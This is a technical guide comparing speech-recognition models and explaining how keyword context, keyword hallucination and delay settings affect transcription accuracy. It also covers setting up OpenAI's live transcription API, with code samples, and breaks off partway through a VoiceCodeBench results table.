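*ContextASR-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much different kinds of context help models recognise names and technical terms. Its roughly 41,000 recordings, in English and Mandarin, contain more than 300,000 of these terms. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the texts, and speech synthesis turned them into audio in voices modelled on 20,000 real speakers. Two speech recognisers checked the pronunciation, and the researchers kept a recording only if at most 3% of its speech sounds were wrong.

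In half of the benchmark's recordings, a single speaker talks about a specialist subject. In the other half, several speakers discuss a film and mention its cast and characters. Each recording comes with a vague hint, which is the subject area or the film's title, and a precise hint, which is a list of the names and terms in the recording. The table shows the percentage of names and terms that four models failed to reproduce exactly in English.

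| Model | Specialist speech: no context | Subject area | Exact list | Film talk: no context | Film title | Exact list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 21.3 | 21.1 | 8.7 | 20.5 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.5 | 18.6 | 8.0 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 11.3 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 26.8 | 25.8 | 4.6 | 23.3 | 17.8 | 3.6 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 30.2 | 29.9 | 6.5 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 5.5 |

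Naming the subject area made almost no difference. Giving the film title helped more, by 1 to 6 points, because a title identifies a particular cast, while a subject like "medicine" covers thousands of terms. The exact list cut misses by at least a third, and usually by more than half. OpenAI's gains of 3.6 and 6.1 points from descriptions are similar to those from film titles, but the tests are too different to compare directly.

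This suggests that developers should write a specific prompt and list any names they know in advance. For a discussion of *Casablanca*, the prompt should include the film's title, not just "a conversation about a film", and the cast's names should go in `keywords`.

The two Baichuan models seem to have used the list best, but their transcripts were worse overall. On specialist speech, with the exact list, their word error rates were 7.5% and 8.2%, compared with 4.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 2.9% for Kimi-Audio. Wang and colleagues found severe hallucination in the Baichuan output. Sometimes the models repeated the terms in the prompt instead of transcribing the speech, which produces a high score on names because every name appears in the transcript.

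Another reason ContextASR-Bench overstates the benefit of the exact list is that the list contained every term in the recording and nothing else. Developers can almost never make such a list before they have a transcript. The speech was also clean and synthetic. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but all the models in the table show much the same pattern.

### What happens when the list is long

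Real keyword lists contain many words that nobody says. *Contextual Earnings-22* (Durmus, Cen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real speech. Its 760 clips, each 15 seconds long, come from 55 recordings of company earnings calls, and the main test used 630 of the clips. Each clip contains the name of at least one person, company or product. GPT-5 extracted the names from the existing transcripts, and people checked the clips by ear and corrected words in 29.5% of them.

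Every system transcribed the clips with no list, with a list of only the names in the clip, and with a list of all the names from the call, which usually lasted about an hour. The full list resembles what a company would supply. Durmus and colleagues then measured recall (the share of spoken names that the system got right) and precision (the share of names in its output that the speaker said at that point).

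Both kinds of list improved a combined score for precision and recall in all six systems, and most systems did better with the short list. The full list mainly hurt precision, because systems inserted names from elsewhere in the call. The lists had a smaller, mixed effect on word error rate, which rose for whisper-1, OpenAI's old model.

Giving Whisper models the correct names can cause other errors. In one clip, a speaker introduces "Nico Margaronis of BRI Danareksa". Without a list of names, whisper-1 transcribed the sentence almost correctly, with "Meiko" for "Nico" and "Danarexa" for "Danareksa". With the correct names supplied, it transcribed only the opening thanks. In another clip, it spelled "Samarth Agarwal" and "Citi" correctly but translated the surrounding English into Swedish. The open-source version of Whisper, given the company name "Sify", wrote "Sify" more than a dozen times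 in a row.

Whisper treats a prompt as the text that came just before the recording, and speech wouldn't normally follow a bare list of names, which probably explains some of this. GPT-Transcribe has a separate field for keywords and may not have the same problem, but Durmus and colleagues didn't test it. They work for Argmax, whose own system was one of the six tested.

Huber and Waibel measured the effect of list length more precisely, using lists with up to 250 irrelevant words. The table gives the error rates on the listed words in their largest test, nearly 48 hours of English speech from YouTube. The first two rows show their own versions of Whisper, and the others show language models that take in audio.

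| System | No list | Only the right words | Right words plus 250 others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper with list-reading layers | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Whisper with temporary vocabulary | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

VibeVoice-ASR was the best of the five with a perfect list, but 250 extra words raised its error rate nearly sevenfold. The error rates of the two Whisper versions hardly rose. The extra words seem to have hurt the language models mostly by making the useful entry harder to find. When Huber and Waibel removed the right words and left only irrelevant ones, these models recognized the rare words about as well as they did with no list.

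If GPT-Transcribe is a prompted language model, long keyword lists may greatly reduce its accuracy too. OpenAI's advice to include only relevant terms is consistent with this, though it doesn't recommend a maximum number. The order of the list may also matter. The language models in the study did better on words near the beginning of the prompt, so it makes sense to put the most important keywords first.

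A shop with 5,000 products should look up the customer's record and send only the customer's name and the dozen products they own, rather than 5,000 keywords with every call. Huber and Waibel tried a more general solution, in which Qwen3-Omni first judged whether each word on the list was in the recording. With 250 irrelevant words on the list, this filter cut VibeVoice-ASR's error rate from 27.9% to 8.7%. But it needs a separate pass over the audio for every word, and it sometimes removes a word that the speaker did say. With a perfect list, the filter raised VibeVoice-ASR's error rate from 4.2% to 8.2%.

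Another option for a huge catalogue is to have a text model correct the spelling afterwards, which OpenAI suggests for whisper-1. A text model can work from a much longer list of terms. However, it doesn't receive the audio, so it may replace a correct but unusual word with a familiar one.

### How a hint puts an unspoken word in the transcript

The same arithmetic that makes context useful can also cause keyword hallucination. Suppose a clinic lists "Celebrex", a painkiller, as a keyword, and a patient says "Celexa", an antidepressant. If the sound favours "Celexa" by 20 to 1 but the keyword hint favours "Celebrex" by 50 to 1, the combined odds are 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1, in favour of "Celebrex", so the model writes the wrong drug name.

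If a clear recording favoured "Celexa" by 1,000 to 1, it would still be 20 times as likely as the other word after the same hint. If a poor phone line favoured "Celexa" by only 3 to 1, the hint would make the other word about 17 times as likely.

A strong hint is sometimes appropriate. If patients at this clinic mention Celebrex 50 times as often as Celexa, then "Celebrex" is the better guess for that muddy sound, and it will be right about 71% of the time. But the model makes avoidable mistakes when it gives the hint more weight than the facts justify. If Celebrex is only three times as common, the correct odds are 20 to 3 in favour of "Celexa", and a model that treats the hint as 50 to 1 will choose "Celebrex" and usually be wrong. The developer can't correct this directly, because OpenAI provides no setting for the strength of a keyword.

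There is some evidence that language models do overweight text. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examines the attention weights of such models, the numbers that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. For words the models invented, the weights leaned markedly towards the text and away from the audio.

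*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) found similar overweighting of context in only one model. It tested speech from people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles slur the speech. When the prompt included the speaker's diagnosis, the hallucination rate of Gemma-4-4B Think, a small model, rose from 3.9% to 17.5%. For most of the other models, the added context caused hallucinations in 1–3% of cases and eliminated them in about as many. Overweighting therefore seems to be a fault of particular models, so developers can't infer from results for Baichuan, Gemma or Whisper how often GPT-Transcribe will overweight context. OpenAI gives no rate for its own models.

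Long lists add to the risk because they give the model more chances to make a mistake. If each irrelevant keyword had a 0.1% chance of wrongly appearing in a given transcript, ten of them would cause errors in about 1% of transcripts and 250 would cause errors in about 22%.

The clinic could reduce the risk by listing both medicines. If the two hints are equally strong, they cancel out, and the audio favours what the patient said by 20 to 1. *NIM4-ASR* describes a similar method in training, using similar-sounding words to keep the model from relying too much on the list. OpenAI doesn't document this technique, so a clinic should test it on its own recordings first and use it only for pairs that people actually confuse.

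Account numbers are the riskiest keywords. OpenAI uses AC-42 in its examples, and this keyword is harmless if the number merely comes up in conversation. But suppose a support line verifies callers by asking for their account number, and the application has supplied the expected number as a keyword. If a caller says "AC-52" over a bad line, the model may transcribe it as "AC-42" and the caller may pass the check. An application that needs to test what a caller knows should therefore leave the answer out of the context.

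## Setting up live transcription and choosing the delay

Live transcription takes more programming than transcribing an uploaded file because the application has to keep a connection open, mark where each turn ends, and replace its provisional captions when the final text arrives.

### Opening and configuring the session

A program on a server connects over WebSocket to `/v1/realtime?intent=transcription` with its ordinary API key. (A browser would use WebRTC instead.) When the session is ready, the server sends a `session.created` message, and the program replies with its configuration:

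```json
{
  "type": "session.update",
  "session": {
    "type": "transcription",
    "audio": {"input": {
      "turn_detection": null,
      "format": {"type": "audio/pcm", "rate": 24000},
      "transcription": {
        "delay": "medium",
        "languages": ["en"],
        "model": "gpt-live-transcribe"
      }
    }}
  }
}
```

The `format` entry specifies uncompressed mono audio at 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample. The program must convert audio at any other sample rate before sending it. If it sent 16,000-sample-per-second audio without converting it, the server would treat the speech as 1.5 times faster and higher in pitch.

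Any context fields go next to `delay`.

### Sending audio and marking the end of a turn

The program now sends the sound in small pieces, each in an `input_audio_buffer.append` message. OpenAI's sample code sends 9,600 bytes at a time, which is a fifth of a second of audio. Microsoft's *realtime audio reference*, which covers the Azure version of the interface, allows up to 15 MiB per message, enough for more than four minutes. But waiting to fill a large message delays the captions by the length of the audio in it.

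The audio collects in a buffer on the server. The program sends `input_audio_buffer.commit` to get the final text of a turn, so it has to detect when the person has stopped speaking.

GPT-Live-Transcribe supports neither of OpenAI's own turn detectors, `server_vad` and `semantic_vad`, so `turn_detection` must be null or absent. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The model can start transcribing before a turn ends, so it needs a detector less than a model that waits for complete turns. The application still needs its own voice activity detection (VAD) to trigger the final text.

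A simple detector checks every few hundredths of a second whether the sound is speech, and ends the turn after a set length of silence. A 300-millisecond limit would end the turn mid-number when a caller pauses to read the next digits off a card, while a two-second limit would delay every final text by two seconds. Kyutai, a French research lab that publishes speech models, believes no single waiting time fits all cases. Its smaller recogniser instead uses both the words and the intonation to estimate the probability that the speaker has finished. Silence after "My account number is" is probably a pause, while silence after "that's all, thanks" is probably the end of the turn.

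Some applications can avoid the problem. If the user holds down a button to talk, releasing the button can trigger the commit. In a lecture with few long pauses, the deltas keep the captions updated, but the program should still commit at a short pause every 20 or 30 seconds so that final text replaces the drafts.

Committing an empty buffer causes an error. A developer who posted *Realtime GPT socket closes with code 1005 after greeting* on OpenAI's forum was told by the server that it expected at least 100 ms of audio, and then lost the connection. That was with an older conversation model, but the error is easy to guard against. At this sample rate, 100 ms of audio is 4,800 bytes, so the program can count the bytes it has sent since the last commit and skip the next commit if there are fewer than that.

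### Matching final texts to turns

Final texts can arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a caller says "Cancel the order" and then, after a pause, "No, keep it," and the program commits these as two turns. If the server finishes the second, shorter turn first and the program prints each text as it arrives, the record reads "No, keep it. Cancel the order."

OpenAI doesn't guarantee the order of final texts from different turns, presumably because its servers process the turns separately. To let programs sort them, it gives each turn an identifier, the `item_id`, and includes it in the confirmation of the commit and in every delta and final text. This Python code keeps the turns in order:

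```python
turns, drafts, finals = [], {}, {}

def handle(event):
    kind = event["type"].split(".")[-1]
    item = event.get("item_id")
    if kind == "committed":
        turns.append(item)
    elif kind == "delta":
        drafts[item] = drafts.get(item, "") + event["delta"]
    elif kind == "completed":
        finals[item] = event["transcript"]
    elif kind == "failed":
        finals[item] = "[not transcribed]"
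    elif kind == "error":
        raise RuntimeError(event["error"]["message"])

def captions():
    unfinished = [i for i in drafts if i not in turns]
    return " ".join(finals.get(i, drafts.get(i, ""))
                    for i in turns + unfinished)
```

The program calls `handle` for every message from the server and `captions` whenever it redraws the screen. Each turn shows its draft until the final text arrives, and the turn in progress always comes last. If OpenAI fails to transcribe a turn, a marker takes its place so that readers notice the gap.

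### Why waiting makes the text more accurate

Suppose someone on a boat says, "The sails are down, so start the engine." "Sails" and "sales" sound the same, and people say "the sales are down" far more often, so "sales" is the better guess after four words. The words that favour "sails" come more than a second later, and only a recogniser that waits can use them.

Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues at Kyutai give a mathematical version of this in *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (2025). In their example, a program must say whether each coin flip in a series differs from the next one. If it answers immediately, it is right half the time, however clever it is, but if it waits for one more flip, it is always right.

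OpenAI has not published how GPT-Live-Transcribe's delay works. *Voxtral Realtime* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the method used in a comparable model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's model processes sound in steps of 80 ms and uses only sound that has already arrived. At every step it outputs one symbol, which can be a piece of a word, a marker that a word is starting, or padding, which means there is nothing to show yet. In the training examples, each word appears only after the speaker has finished it and a set delay has passed, so the model learns to output padding until then. Liu and colleagues varied the delay at random between 80 and 2,400 ms during training and gave the model the current value as an input, so a single model can run at any of these delays.

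*Look Less, Hear Better* (2026), which builds on Kyutai's similar method, gives the rule for placing a word as a formula:

step at which the text starts = ⌈end of the word ÷ 80 ms⌉ + delay in steps

The brackets mean rounding up. If "sails" ends 700 ms into the recording, the first term is 9. A delay of 480 ms adds 6 steps, so the word appears at step 15, which is 1.2 seconds in. By then the speaker has only reached "down". A delay of 2,400 ms adds 30 steps, so the word appears at 3.1 seconds, after the sentence has ended.

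The table applies this rule to the whole sentence, which takes 2.4 seconds to say. The word timings are invented, and the captions are those shown before the program commits the turn.

| Time | Spoken so far | Caption with 480 ms delay | Caption with 2,400 ms delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 s | The sails are | The | |
| 1.5 s | The sails are down, so | The sales are | |
| 2.5 s | (whole sentence) | The sales are down, so start the | |
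| 3.0 s | | The sales are down, so start the engine | The |
| 3.5 s | | (same) | The sails are |
| 5.0 s | | (same) | The sails are down, so start the engine |

With the short delay, the reader can follow almost at the speaker's pace but sees a wrong word. The long delay produces the right caption, but the screen stays empty until the speaker has finished, and the text stays 2.4 seconds behind from then on. That lag is tolerable in a lecture but awkward in a conversation, where the reader would miss the moment to reply.

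No practical delay removes every such error. Zeghidour and colleagues point out that sometimes only later discussion makes clear which name a speaker meant.

### How much accuracy a longer delay buys

Liu and colleagues measured the same model's word error rate at four delays. The table gives the results in percent. FLEURS contains recordings in many languages, of which they used 13, and CHiME-4 contains English speech in noisy places. The last row is a different Mistral model, Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, which works from the complete recording.

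| Delay | Short English recordings | Long English recordings | FLEURS | CHiME-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 ms | 9.95 | 9.29 | 10.80 | 18.07 |
| 480 ms | 8.47 | 7.73 | 8.72 | 15.00 |
| 960 ms | 7.94 | 7.13 | 7.70 | 13.17 |
| 2,400 ms | 7.72 | 6.93 | 6.73 | 12.18 |
| Complete recording | 7.27 | 7.11 | 5.90 | 10.42 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the first increases in delay. On short English recordings, going from 240 to 480 ms avoids about 1.5 errors per hundred words, while going from 960 to 2,400 ms avoids only 0.2. Longer delays help more with noisy audio. On CHiME-4, that last increase still avoids one error per hundred words, and the whole range avoids almost six. Multilingual accuracy also keeps improving up to the longest delay.

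Another model also made fewer errors with a longer delay. *X2-Turn* (2026) reports that when the delay rose from 480 to 2,400 ms, error rates on Mandarin speech fell from 2.57% to 1.48% on one easy test set and from 9.25% to 7.68% on recordings of meetings.

Kyutai's results suggest that a live model with a longer delay can be nearly as accurate as one that transcribes finished files. Its larger English model, with a delay of 2.5 seconds, had an average error rate of 6.4% on eight test sets, against 5.6% for the best file model in the comparison. Liu and colleagues found Kyutai's smaller model, which has a 500 ms delay, much less accurate on their short English recordings, with an error rate of 12.3% against 8.1% for the larger one. But that gap overstates the effect of the delay, because the faster model is less than half the size and also handles French.

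A fixed delay is longer than most words need, because they are clear as soon as the speaker has said them. *X2Streaming-ASR* (2026) describes a model that waits only when it is uncertain. On a Mandarin test, it got 1.53% of characters wrong with an average latency of 32 ms, although latency reached 320 ms or more for some characters. Forcing the model to wait 640 ms after every character gave about the same accuracy, at roughly 13 times the average latency. GPT-Live-Transcribe may work this way, or it may use a fixed delay like Voxtral Realtime.

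### OpenAI's five delay settings

OpenAI offers five levels in the `delay` field and suggests a use for each:

| Setting | Suggested use |
| --- | --- |
| `minimal` | Interactions where speed matters most |
| `low` | Live captions that should appear quickly |
| `medium` | A balance between speed and accuracy |
| `high` | Text that has to be accurate more than immediate |
| `xhigh` | Work that can tolerate the longest wait |

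OpenAI doesn't guarantee a specific delay in milliseconds for any of the settings, and it warns that the delay can vary with the model's configuration. Developers therefore can't use Mistral's results to look up the error rate for "low". Results from the open models suggest that accuracy improves a lot with the first increases in delay and only a little with later ones, but developers have to measure the actual delays and error rates on their own audio.

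OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about which models support `delay`. Its technical reference restricts the setting to the older GPT-Realtime-Whisper, while its guides use it with GPT-Live-Transcribe. The guides appear to be right. A developer who tried the new model on its release day reported in *Realtime API Transcription Feedback*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that higher settings delayed the first partial text.

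The same developer found that, on average, the setting did not affect when the final text arrived. That makes sense if the commit makes the server stop waiting for more sound. Kyutai's voice assistant uses such a shortcut. When the speaker stops, the server processes the remaining audio at four times normal speed, which cuts a 500 ms wait to about 125 ms.

If this holds generally, a long delay has little downside in applications that only use final texts. A program that takes short spoken commands has to wait for the end of the command anyway, so it might as well use `xhigh`. The evidence is limited, though, because the developer called the experiments initial and used only short texts without context. For the lecture captions, `low` or `medium` is the natural starting point, with a higher setting if the hall is noisy.

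OpenAI also links longer delays to more accurate final transcripts, so at a low setting an error like "sales" could remain after the commit.

### What goes wrong

Captions flicker when the software changes words that people have already read. OpenAI tells developers to plan for later deltas that correct earlier text, but a delta contains only a piece of text and doesn't show which earlier words it replaces. The safest method is to add deltas to a draft and replace the whole draft at the end of the turn, as the code above does. The reader may see "sales" change to "sails" once, when the draft is replaced. Showing drafts in grey prepares readers for this, and a higher delay setting should reduce the number of changes. Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API* describes a clearer separation, with one field for speculative captions and another for final text.

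Speaker labels can take much longer to settle than words. According to the *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026), text from one of Google's cloud services settled after about 1.5 seconds, but a word's speaker label kept changing for another 16 to 31 seconds. A developer who adds speaker labels from another service to live captions will probably need to correct them afterwards.

When the application commits too early, the transcript contains fragments that look like complete sentences, such as "My account number is eight four." followed by "Seven two." Waiting for a longer silence before committing fixes this. First syllables can also go missing if the application sends audio only after its detector detects speech. To prevent this, the application can keep the last half second of sound in memory and send that first. It can also send all the audio and use the detector only for commits,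 but then the customer pays for the silences.

Text can also arrive later and later during a long call. In *Transcribing live call (starting stream on Twilio call)*, a developer reported delays of several seconds and incomplete text after one to four minutes, although the connection was stable. The report involved older models, and there is no known similar report about GPT-Live-Transcribe. A ten-second trial would not reveal this problem, and OpenAI advises developers to test long sessions too.

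A Realtime session lasts at most 60 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* guide, so captioning a longer event, such as a 90-minute lecture, requires at least one reconnection even if the network never fails. The application should open and configure the next session in advance. At a pause, it should commit the current turn, wait for the final text, and then switch to the new session.

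An unplanned break is harder to handle because, if the connection drops in the middle of a turn, the application has a draft but no final text. Discarding the audio would lose the end of the sentence, so the application should keep a copy of all audio since the last final text, which takes only 48,000 bytes a second. After reconnecting, it should send the configuration and context again, delete the unfinished drafts so that the beginning of the sentence doesn't appear twice, and resend the saved audio. It should also store each `item_id` with the connection number so that it can't confuse turns from different sessions.

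It is easy to open a conversation session by mistake because the addresses are so similar. OpenAI's general WebSocket instructions put a model name in the address, which opens a session for talking with a model, and that session rejects the transcription settings. If the program ignores the error and keeps sending audio, the captions stay empty, or a conversational model may start answering the speaker. The program should use the address with `intent=transcription` and stop at the first error.

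### Live Dictation in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's Live Dictation brings the same idea to ordinary users. *Vous dictez dans ChatGPT ?* (Aubard, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it in ChatGPT's release notes on 18 November 2026. Previously, ChatGPT transcribed nothing until the user finished recording, so someone dictating a long message might discover only at the end that a contact's name was wrong. Now they can notice the mistake while they are still talking.

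Tapping the audio waveform hides or shows the text, which helps people who find moving words distracting. *ChatGPT Now Transcribes as You Talk* (Faisal, 2026) explains that when the user finishes, the transcript goes into the message box, where they can correct it before sending. Unlike in voice mode, ChatGPT doesn't reply aloud.

OpenAI does not seem to have named the model behind Live Dictation, so developers can't use it as a free trial of GPT-Live-Transcribe. The feature may run on a different model or with settings they can't see.

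## What the published accuracy figures show

Published error rates for GPT-Transcribe range from 3.3% to 19.27%, depending on the test. The highest is OpenAI's own, because its figures cover 22 languages, while most outside testers use only English.

### OpenAI's launch figures

At launch, OpenAI gave two error rates for each new model and compared each with one older model. It posted the figures for GPT-Live-Transcribe on its forum, and IT之家 relayed those for GPT-Transcribe from X.

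| Test | Older model | New model | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Voice, 22 languages | whisper-1: 40.37% | GPT-Transcribe: 19.27% | 52% |
| Real-World Audio Recording, nine languages | whisper-1: 15.21% | GPT-Transcribe: 8.98% | 41% |
| Common Voice, 22 languages | GPT-Realtime-Whisper: 20.33% | GPT-Live-Transcribe: 19.70% | 3% |
| Real-World Audio Recording, nine languages | GPT-Realtime-Whisper: 11.65% | GPT-Live-Transcribe: 9.60% | 18% |

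The relative reduction is the drop divided by the older model's rate. For the first row, that is (40.37 − 19.27) / 40.37, or 52%.

The two new models are almost equally accurate, differing by 0.43 points on Common Voice and 0.62 points on the other test. GPT-Transcribe's improvement looks much larger than GPT-Live-Transcribe's because OpenAI compared them with different older models. It compared GPT-Transcribe with whisper-1, which has been in the API since 2023, and GPT-Live-Transcribe with GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which came out less than three months before it. If OpenAI used the same recordings and scoring for both comparisons, GPT-Realtime-Whisper had already achieved 95% of GPT-Transcribe's improvement over whisper-1 on Common Voice and 57% of it on the other test.

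OpenAI's launch posts have no comparison with gpt-4o-transcribe, so developers who have moved to that model need an outside test.

Common Voice is a public collection of speech recordings started by Mozilla. Volunteers record the speech, mostly by reading short sentences aloud, and other volunteers check it. The collection covers more than a hundred languages, and OpenAI doesn't list the 22 it used. The choice matters because a few hard languages can greatly raise the average error rate. If all 22 count equally, one language on which whisper-1 had an error rate of 120% instead of 20% would raise its average by 4.5 points.

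OpenAI has not named the nine languages in the Real-World Audio Recording benchmark or described where the recordings come from. Everyday recordings are usually harder to transcribe than sentences read aloud, so the lower error rates on this benchmark probably mean that its languages are easier.

OpenAI doesn't explain the term "transcription error rate", which could also matter more in a multilingual test. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so testers usually count wrong characters instead of wrong words. OpenAI may have chosen the vaguer term because it averaged word errors in some languages with character errors in others.

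### Artificial Analysis' English test

Artificial Analysis calculates its index from about eight hours of English speech in three datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Amount | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-AgentTalk | Speech of the kind that voice assistants and phone agents receive | 469 clips, about 250 minutes | 50% |
| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament | 628 clips, about 119 minutes | 25% |
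| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | 6 recordings, about 115 minutes | 25% |

Artificial Analysis made AA-AgentTalk and keeps it private, so developers can't train their models on it. The other two datasets are public. In one AA-AgentTalk clip, a caller gives an account number as "A A C, excuse me, A C C nine nine five two seven".

At launch, The Decoder reported a word error rate (WER) of 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe, about 0.7 percentage points lower than gpt-4o-transcribe. For someone who speaks 150 words a minute, that means about five errors a minute instead of six. The Decoder listed three companies ahead of OpenAI: ElevenLabs (2.3% for Scribe v2), Google (2.9% for Gemini 3 Pro) and Mistral (3.0% for Voxtral Small).

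On this test, Artificial Analysis measured a 4.1% error rate for the version of Whisper that OpenAI hosts, which appears to be whisper-1. GPT-Transcribe makes about 20% fewer errors than whisper-1 in English, compared with 52% fewer across OpenAI's 22 languages, so most of the improvement since whisper-1 is probably in other languages. In English, gpt-4o-transcribe is only 0.1 percentage points better than whisper-1.

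When a model accepts a prompt, Artificial Analysis tells it to "Transcribe the audio verbatim, outputting only spoken words in sequence." OpenAI advises against instructions of this kind. The prompt gives no context about the audio, so the score doesn't reflect any improvement that context could bring. Providing context might lower the error rate, though it could help many competing models too.

### The ranking four months later

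Artificial Analysis has used version 2.2 of the test since May 2026, so scores from July and November are comparable. On 24 November, GPT-Transcribe still had a WER of 3.3%, but 23 of the nearly 70 entries were more accurate. Fourteen of those 23 were also cheaper, and eight of the 14 were faster too. The table shows a selection of entries, with prices converted to dollars per hour of audio and speed as a multiple of real time.

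| Model | Company | WER | Price per hour | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% | $0.17 | 20 |
| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% | $0.20 | 56 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% | $0.10 | 342 |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 2.1% | $0.24 | 49 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 2.3% | $0.10 | 161 |
| AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | AssemblyAI | 2.5% | $0.21 | 109 |
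| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% | $0.30 | 103 |
| GPT-Transcribe | OpenAI | 3.3% | $0.27 | 64 |
| gpt-4o-transcribe | OpenAI | 4.0% | $0.36 | 41 |
| gpt-4o-mini-transcribe | OpenAI | 4.5% | $0.18 | 72 |

Positions in this ranking change quickly. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe was fifth when Google released it on 26 August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER* (2026). Three months later, its score was the same but 12 entries were ahead of it.

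A model's score can also change on the same version of the test. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reported that the Chinese startup's model took first place on 22 September with a rate of 1.7%. By November, its rate was 2.5%. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the change. StepFun may have altered the model, or Artificial Analysis may have rerun the test with different settings.

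MAI-Transcribe-2 is GPT-Transcribe's strongest competitor on price. It makes three errors a minute, compared with five for GPT-Transcribe, and costs just over a third as much. It also labels speakers and timestamps every word, which GPT-Transcribe cannot do. The oral history project would pay $50 instead of $135 to transcribe its 500 hours of interviews, and would get the speaker labels it needs. But Microsoft describes the price as a limited-time offer until the end of 2026. The model's successor, MAI-Transcribe-2.5, costs the same and has been in public preview since 3 December.

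### What rival companies' own tests add

OpenAI's competitors have also published multilingual results, mostly on FLEURS, a public dataset of sentences read aloud. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average WER of 5.2% across 60 languages. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) reports 4.5% across 64 languages. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* reports 5.04% for recorded files and 5.50% for live audio across "top languages and locales".

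These numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking the three models, because each company chose which languages to include, and that choice affects the results. For example, Microsoft AI's product overview, *MAI Transcribe 2*, gives 3.4% for MAI-Transcribe-2 on the same dataset, but only for the top 25 languages.

Microsoft says both of its models beat GPT-Transcribe on FLEURS. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* reports the same for Mistral's new models, using the 45 languages that all the compared systems support. Each company has an interest in the result and chose how to run its test, but their separate findings agree with each other and with the English ranking from Artificial Analysis, which sells no recogniser. Mistral also found that Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 matched Mistral's best model and beat its smaller one. Mistral has little reason to exaggerate a rival's accuracy, so this supports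 Microsoft's claim better than Microsoft's own test does.

### Live models

On 1 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a streaming version of its test that uses the same eight hours of audio. The test program sends the audio at the pace of speech, usually in 20 ms pieces, and requests the model's final text when a separate detector finds that the speaker has stopped. Artificial Analysis reports the WER of that text and how long it took to arrive.

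The test predates GPT-Live-Transcribe but included OpenAI's older model, GPT-Realtime-Whisper. Its WER fell from 7.5% for the first partial text after the end of speech to 5.1% for the final text, an unusually large improvement, since most models hardly improved between those two points. The most accurate model at the time, Cartesia's Ink-2, had a WER of 3.59%.

By September, the ranking included GPT-Live-Transcribe. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) shows it in a chart and reports that SpaceXAI's own model ranked first of 32 for accuracy. GPT-Live-Transcribe was therefore behind Grok, which had a WER of 2.7% two weeks later. If GPT-Live-Transcribe improved on its predecessor by 3% to 18% on this ranking, as it did in OpenAI's figures, its WER would be roughly 4.2% to 4.9%.

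Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026) reported a new leader in October, when the ranking had 38 models. The table also includes Google's live model, with its August result.

| Live model | WER of final text | Wait after speech ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming (Microsoft) | 2.5% | 0.13 s |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 (SpaceXAI) | 2.7% | 0.49 s |
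| Muse Voice Transcribe (Meta) | 3.1% | 0.16 s |
| Ink-2 (Cartesia) | 4.0% | 0.07 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live (Google) | 4.0% | 0.40 s |

GPT-Live-Transcribe is expensive for a live model. OpenAI charges $17 per 1,000 minutes, or $1.02 an hour, which is at the top of the $2 to $17 range for models in the streaming test in June. Microsoft charges $0.54 an hour for MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming as a limited-time offer. But Microsoft AI lists no context feature for its streaming model, so developers can't give it the names or product terms that callers may use. GPT-Live-Transcribe could be the better choice for calls full of unusual names, despite its higher WER on general speech.

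### Exact values in VoiceCodeBench

*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well recognisers preserve values such as email addresses, where one wrong character stops a message from arriving. The researchers paid 85 speakers to read English workplace scripts aloud and kept 300 clips, totalling 5.6 hours. The clips contain 1,482 values of 26 types, including order numbers, prices, web addresses and computer commands. The researchers invented the values, so a model can't have learned them elsewhere. Each system received only the audio, with no prompt or keywords.

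The benchmark's two main scores are the share of all values that are right and the share of clips in which every value is right. Harmless differences in format don't count as errors. For example, "212 555 0104" is acceptable for 212-555-0104, but "500 micrograms" is wrong for 500 mg.

The testing firm Vals AI ran its *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) benchmark on 17 models and published the results on 27 August. GPT-Live-Transcribe came first, getting every value right in 203 of the 300 clips. The table compares it with four of the other models.

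| Model | Clips with every value right | Values right | Words right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 67.7% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
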